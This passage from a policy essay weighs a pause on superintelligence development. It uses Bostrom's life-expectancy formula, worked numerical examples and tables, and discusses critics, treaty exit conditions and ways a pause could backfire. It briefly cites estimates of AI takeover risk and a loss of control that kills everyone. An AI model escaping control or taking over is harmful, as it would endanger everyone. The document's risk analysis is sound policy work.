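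One reader of Barnett's essay argued that people and governments would almost certainly abandon the pause before accepting totalitarianism. Barnett replied that about 26% of the world's population already lives in closed autocracies, so nobody should dismiss the danger. But the existence of autocracies does not show that rival countries would accept a common ruler. If AI is as profitable as Barnett expects, an unpopular pause seems more likely to collapse than to last forever.

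Other supporters of a pause point out that governments control nuclear materials and chemical weapons without a world government, and think governments could control large data centres in the same way. This is a good answer for a pause of a few years, while dangerous training still needs thousands of chips, but a much weaker one for a pause of several decades, unless the ban on research works.

Barnett counts the 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests among those that became indefinite bans, but it had collapsed before the 1963 treaty. Bans on human cloning have lasted, but far fewer people lose money because of them than would because of an AI pause. Companies, investors and patients would all press governments to lift an AI pause.

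Barnett does not consider a truly permanent pause particularly plausible, and he is undecided about a brief one. One of his critics favours creating the means to stop AI even if nobody yet knows how long a pause should last, because it may be too late to create them once they are needed.

### Deciding when to stop

The draft treaty has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting its restrictions once researchers have solved alignment problems successfully for years and agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. Governments would also need strong protections against misuse and a single, internationally monitored project to build superintelligence.

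Governments can tell from these conditions what they are waiting for, but not how much evidence is enough. The conditions may also be hard to meet during the pause. If Amodei and Bostrom are right that safety researchers learn most from more capable systems, a ban on building those systems would slow the research needed to end the pause. The treaty's exemption for safety evaluations, which allows supervised runs above the usual limit, could help.

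Member countries would review the treaty every three years, but nothing would change unless the council agreed. Either the United States or China could therefore keep the restrictions in place on its own. With an expiry date, the restrictions would continue only if both agreed. If each government were equally likely to want the pause to end or to continue at a review, and they decided independently, the pause would have a 25% chance of ending under the treaty's rule and a 75% chance with an expiry date.

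An expiry date protects people against a pause that lasts too long, but makes the pause more likely to end while the danger remains. Governments could reduce the risk of ending too early by agreeing in advance on test results that would extend the pause for a limited time, perhaps six months, and by requiring a new decision for each further extension. They would also need to limit training after the pause to prevent a rush.

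## Working through a complete appraisal of a two-year pause

Suppose a company could launch superintelligence today with a 20% chance of killing everyone, and its government is considering a two-year pause first. The government wants to know whether the pause would give people alive now more years of life. The case and its risks are invented, but the life expectancies come from Bostrom, who uses an average of 40 more years without superintelligence and 1,400 after a successful launch.

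The baseline is a launch today, which gives each person 0.8 × 1,400, or 1,120, expected years. For a launch after two years, Bostrom's formula becomes:

expected years = 1.95 + 0.951 × (1 − risk at launch) × 1,400

The 1.95 is the time an average person lives during the pause, and 0.951 is the chance of surviving it. The pause could turn out in three ways:

- It works. Safety research cuts the risk by 20% a year, to 12.8% after two years, and people can expect 1,163 years.
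- It only delays the launch. The risk stays at 20%, and people can expect 1,067 years.
- It lets a less careful rival launch today at a risk of 30%, and people can expect 0.7 × 1,400, or 980, years.

If the government puts the chances of these outcomes at 50%, 30% and 20%, the pause gives an average of 1,098 years, about 22 fewer than launching today. By this measure, the government should not pause.

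### Why the answer changes with the assumptions

The table shows how much each outcome raises or lowers expected years compared with launching today. The last column leaves out the rival and gives the lowest chance of success at which the pause is worthwhile.

| What the appraiser counts | Pause works | Pause only delays | Rival launches first | All three, at 50%, 30% and 20% | Chance of working needed without the rival |
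|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years after success | +3.9% | −4.7% | −12.5% | −2.0% | 55% |
| 1,400 years, discounted at 3% | +4.9% | −3.1% | −12.5% | −1.0% | 39% |
| 60 years after success | +7.7% | −0.8% | −12.5% | +1.1% | 10% |
| 1,400 years, with the actual death rate | +7.5% | −1.4% | −12.5% | +0.8% | 15% |
| Humanity's survival only | +9.0% | none | −12.5% | +2.0% | any |

In the first row, if the pause works, people gain 2 years by living through it and 96 because the launch is safer, but they lose 55 because about 5% of them die before the launch. The net gain is 43 years. If the risk doesn't fall, they gain only the 2 years and still lose the 55, a net loss of 53. Because this loss is larger than the gain from a successful pause, the pause has to work more than half the time for people to gain on average.

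If a successful launch gives people only 60 years, the pause adds about half a year per person on average instead of taking away 22. Someone who dies during the pause misses 48 expected years instead of 1,120. Those deaths reduce the average by 2.3 years per person, but the time people live during the pause makes up for nearly all of that. A pause that doesn't improve safety therefore does little harm, so even a small chance that it will improve safety justifies the risk.

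At a 3% discount rate, the 1,400 years are worth only about 33 years today, so each death during the pause is a smaller loss. But discounting also makes the survivors' two-year wait for the benefits a loss. The required chance of success therefore falls only to 39%, and the danger from the rival still makes the pause a slight loss.

The fourth row replaces the formula's constant death rate with the actual one. The formula assumes that 1 in 40 people die each year, or 200 million out of eight billion. The actual number is about 62 million, because most people are far younger than the age at which they will die. At the actual rate, about 1.5% of people die during a two-year pause instead of 4.9%. The pause then gains about 9 years per person, even though a successful launch still brings 1,400. Bostrom's constant rate is a reasonable simplification over several decades, but over two years it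 roughly triples the number of deaths. The figures below keep his rate, so they make the pause look worse than it would at the actual rate.

Someone who cares only whether humanity survives ignores the people who die waiting for AI's benefits and considers only the chance of survival, which the pause raises from 80% to 81.6%. If future generations count in full, this gain of 1.6 percentage points outweighs the two-year delay.

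The appraisal also has to include lost output. Under the middle estimate of AI's effect on growth, the pause would cost each American about $8,000 over ten years, allowing for the 20% chance that the rival launches anyway. At Jones's figure of $100,000 for each percentage point of risk avoided, the extra safety is worth $160,000. Lost output matters little unless the high growth estimate is right, in which case it would roughly equal the value of the extra safety.

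The chance that the rival launches first has the largest effect on the result. If the odds of the pause working rather than achieving nothing stay at 5 to 3, the pause breaks even on the first row's assumptions when that chance is about 5%. If people would live 60 years after success, it breaks even at 27%. The government should therefore find out who else could launch before it debates how long people might live.

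### Three kinds of pause

Formulas like these assume that somebody can choose the launch date. Bostrom warns that the ideal date may be out of reach, or that governments may reach it only by methods that could make the timing much worse. He calls this the theory of the second best, after a result in economics which shows that when one part of an ideal plan is impossible, carrying out the other parts can be worse than following a different plan. For example, a two-year pause might be ideal if everyone took part but worse than no pause if only the most careful company did.

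Bostrom distinguishes three kinds of pause. In the first, the leading developer uses up its lead on extra precautions. No rival can overtake it while the lead lasts, and the pause ends by itself when one catches up. Such a pause needs no new regulator and is unlikely to become permanent. If the leader is six months ahead and pauses for that long, with the same odds of success and no danger from a rival, people gain about 5 years each, whereas they lose 22 from the two-year pause. But he notes that it is currently unclear who is ahead, and that any lead is only a few months.

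The second kind is a moratorium imposed by one government. It can last longer, but it does not bind foreign rivals. Bostrom thinks it is less likely to last too long if officials adopt it for practical reasons than if a mass movement turns people against the idea of superintelligence. A government could instead allow a launch once a system met a safety standard. Bostrom considers this better in theory, but doubts that officials could define the standard precisely enough.

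An international ban, his third kind, could reduce the chance that a rival launches first if governments enforce it strictly. If they don't, development continues in the least cooperative countries or in secret. But strict enforcement also makes an overly long halt more likely, because no country could continue development while the ban lasted. Even if a two-year pause were certain to work, a 4% chance of it becoming permanent would cancel the gain, since a permanent pause would leave people with 40 years instead of 1,163. If people got 60 years after success, cancelling the gain would take a 32% chance.

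Bostrom also considers a more limited agreement. If American and Chinese projects were equally advanced, neither could pause alone without falling behind. But both might suspend large training runs for a fixed time and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres were idle.

Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, estimates how much time similar options might provide. A leading company might have two to nine months for safety work, the US government might secure one to three years, and strong international cooperation might allow ten. He puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under the ten-year plan and 75% if developers make almost no effort. If a takeover killed everyone, people could expect about 1,023 years of life under the ten-year plan, on Bostrom's formula. Launching at once would give them 350 years if the risk were 75%, and 1,120 if it were 20%.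 The ten-year plan therefore increases expected years of life only if the risk without it is above about 27%. Greenblatt nevertheless concludes that most effort should go into the plans that need less political support.

### How a pause could backfire

Bostrom lists 14 ways that a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Each would change a number in the example.

| Number in the example | What could make it worse |
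|---|---|
| 50% chance that the pause works | Officials write rules that add paperwork without reducing the danger. Some campaigners turn to extremism, and politics becomes too polarised for careful laws. |
| 20% yearly fall in risk | AI companies unite against the campaign, and safety researchers lose money and influence. |
| 12.8% risk after the pause | Unused chips and methods allow a rush afterwards. A pause that came too early leaves people unwilling to pause again when it would help more. |
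| 20% chance that a rival launches first | Work moves underground or to less careful developers. Countries that signed an agreement cheat. The campaign convinces governments that AI is a strategic prize. |
| 30% risk if the rival launches | An exemption for national security moves the work to the military, with less oversight and perhaps less competent safety research. |
| 2.5% yearly death rate | People stay exposed for longer to the misuse of existing AI and to other dangers that better AI could reduce. A recession makes countries more hostile, or accusations of cheating start a conflict. |
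| 1,400 good years after success | The system that enforces the pause pushes society towards totalitarian rule. |
| Two years of delay | The pause becomes a permanent ban, or governments keep extending it. |
| 20% risk without a pause | Governments ignore the campaign, no catastrophe follows, and people dismiss later warnings. |

Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely these possibilities are, but the example shows how bad some of them would have to be to cancel the pause's benefit. If paperwork replaced research and the risk fell by less than about 10% a year, even a pause with no rival would lose life-years. If the pause otherwise worked, a rush afterward that added more than three percentage points to the risk would cancel the gain. So would a doubling of the formula's death rate during the pause, perhaps from a war or an engineered pandemic.

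An appraiser should not subtract all 14 from the result, because that would count some risks twice. The example's 30% chance that the pause only delays the launch is already partly due to the risk of useless rules, and its 20% chance that a rival goes first is partly due to the risk of cheating. A permanent ban is different because none of the three outcomes includes it.

A campaign can also do good without achieving a pause, and this benefit belongs in an appraisal of the campaign but not of the pause. Bostrom suggests that governments might fund more safety research as a more acceptable alternative, or prepare more seriously for AGI. If a failed campaign lowered the risk from an immediate launch from 20% to 19%, each person would gain 14 expected years of life without having to wait.

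### How going ahead could fail

So far, the pause in this example can fail in two ways, but without a pause the company always launches its system at a risk of exactly 20%. In a real race, the company might cut its final safety tests because a competitor was close, or the competitor might launch first.

The pause's earlier loss of 22 years came from assuming that only a pause could lead to a careless launch. Suppose instead that without a pause there is a 20% chance of a careless launch, at the higher risk of 30%. Not pausing then gives 0.8 × 1,120 + 0.2 × 980, or 1,092, expected years. The pause still gives 1,098, so it now gains 6 years. It breaks even when the chance of a careless launch without a pause is about 16%.

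A pause could change the 20% chance of a careless launch. That chance would probably rise if one company paused alone, and could fall if all the leading companies paused.

Axios' *First look* (2026) lists other failures that supporters of slower development want to avoid. People could lose control of AI, governments could have too little time to make policy, a few countries and companies could gain too much power, and many workers could lose their jobs. The 20% risk already covers a loss of control that kills everyone. The other failures would mostly lower the quality of life after a launch that nobody counts as a catastrophe.

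Suppose there is a 10% chance that a successful but hurried launch leaves a few people in charge of everyone else, and that this makes each later year worth half as much. The value of launching today then falls by 5%, from 1,120 good years to 1,064. If this outcome were just as likely after a pause, both choices would lose about the same share and their ranking would hardly change. An appraiser should count this risk in favour of the pause only if somebody would use the two years to prevent it, perhaps by passing laws on who may control such a system.

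### Signs of a bad appraisal

Comparing an ideal version of one choice with a realistic version of the other can skew an appraisal. In this example, the conclusion varies greatly depending on which versions an appraiser compares. The table shows how pausing changes expected years per person.

| | Launch with no careless rival | Launch with a 20% chance of carelessness |
|---|---|---|
| Pause that is certain to work | +43 | +71 |
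| Pause that may fail | −22 | +6 |

A campaigner who promises 71 years is comparing a perfect pause with a flawed race, while a critic who warns of losing 22 is comparing a flawed pause with an orderly launch. Their arithmetic is correct, but each assumes that only the option they oppose can go wrong. The bottom right cell is the fairest comparison because it allows for either option to go wrong.

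Another sign is a single figure for risk. "The risk is 20%" leaves out how far the risk would fall during a pause, which can matter more than the starting figure. It also doesn't show how the result depends on the starting figure. Even a pause that worked would lose people about 12 expected years if the risk today were 10%, but it would gain them about 153 if the risk were 40%. With Bostrom's death rate, the pause would break even at a starting risk of about 12%. An appraiser who can't tell whether the risk is 10% or 40% should report both results.

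We can't calculate the length of a delay without a baseline, which is the date superintelligence would have arrived without the delay. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* states that superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if governments had not delayed it until 2040. Readers can therefore see that the delay is ten years, and can dispute the 2030 date. If superintelligence would not have arrived until 2037, the same plan would delay it by only three years. In Bostrom's formula, about 22% of people die during a ten-year wait and 7% during a three-year one.

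An appraisal is also unreliable if the proposal has no exit condition, because the length of the delay is then unknown. In the example, the government could commit to a review after one year and lift the pause if the risk had not fallen from 20% to about 16%. If the government could reliably tell from the review that the pause was achieving nothing, the loss from such a pause would fall from 53 years per person to 27. If the pause was working, the government would have reason to extend it to the best total length, about 3.2 years, but the extra 14 months beyond two years would add only about 6 years to a person's life expectancy.
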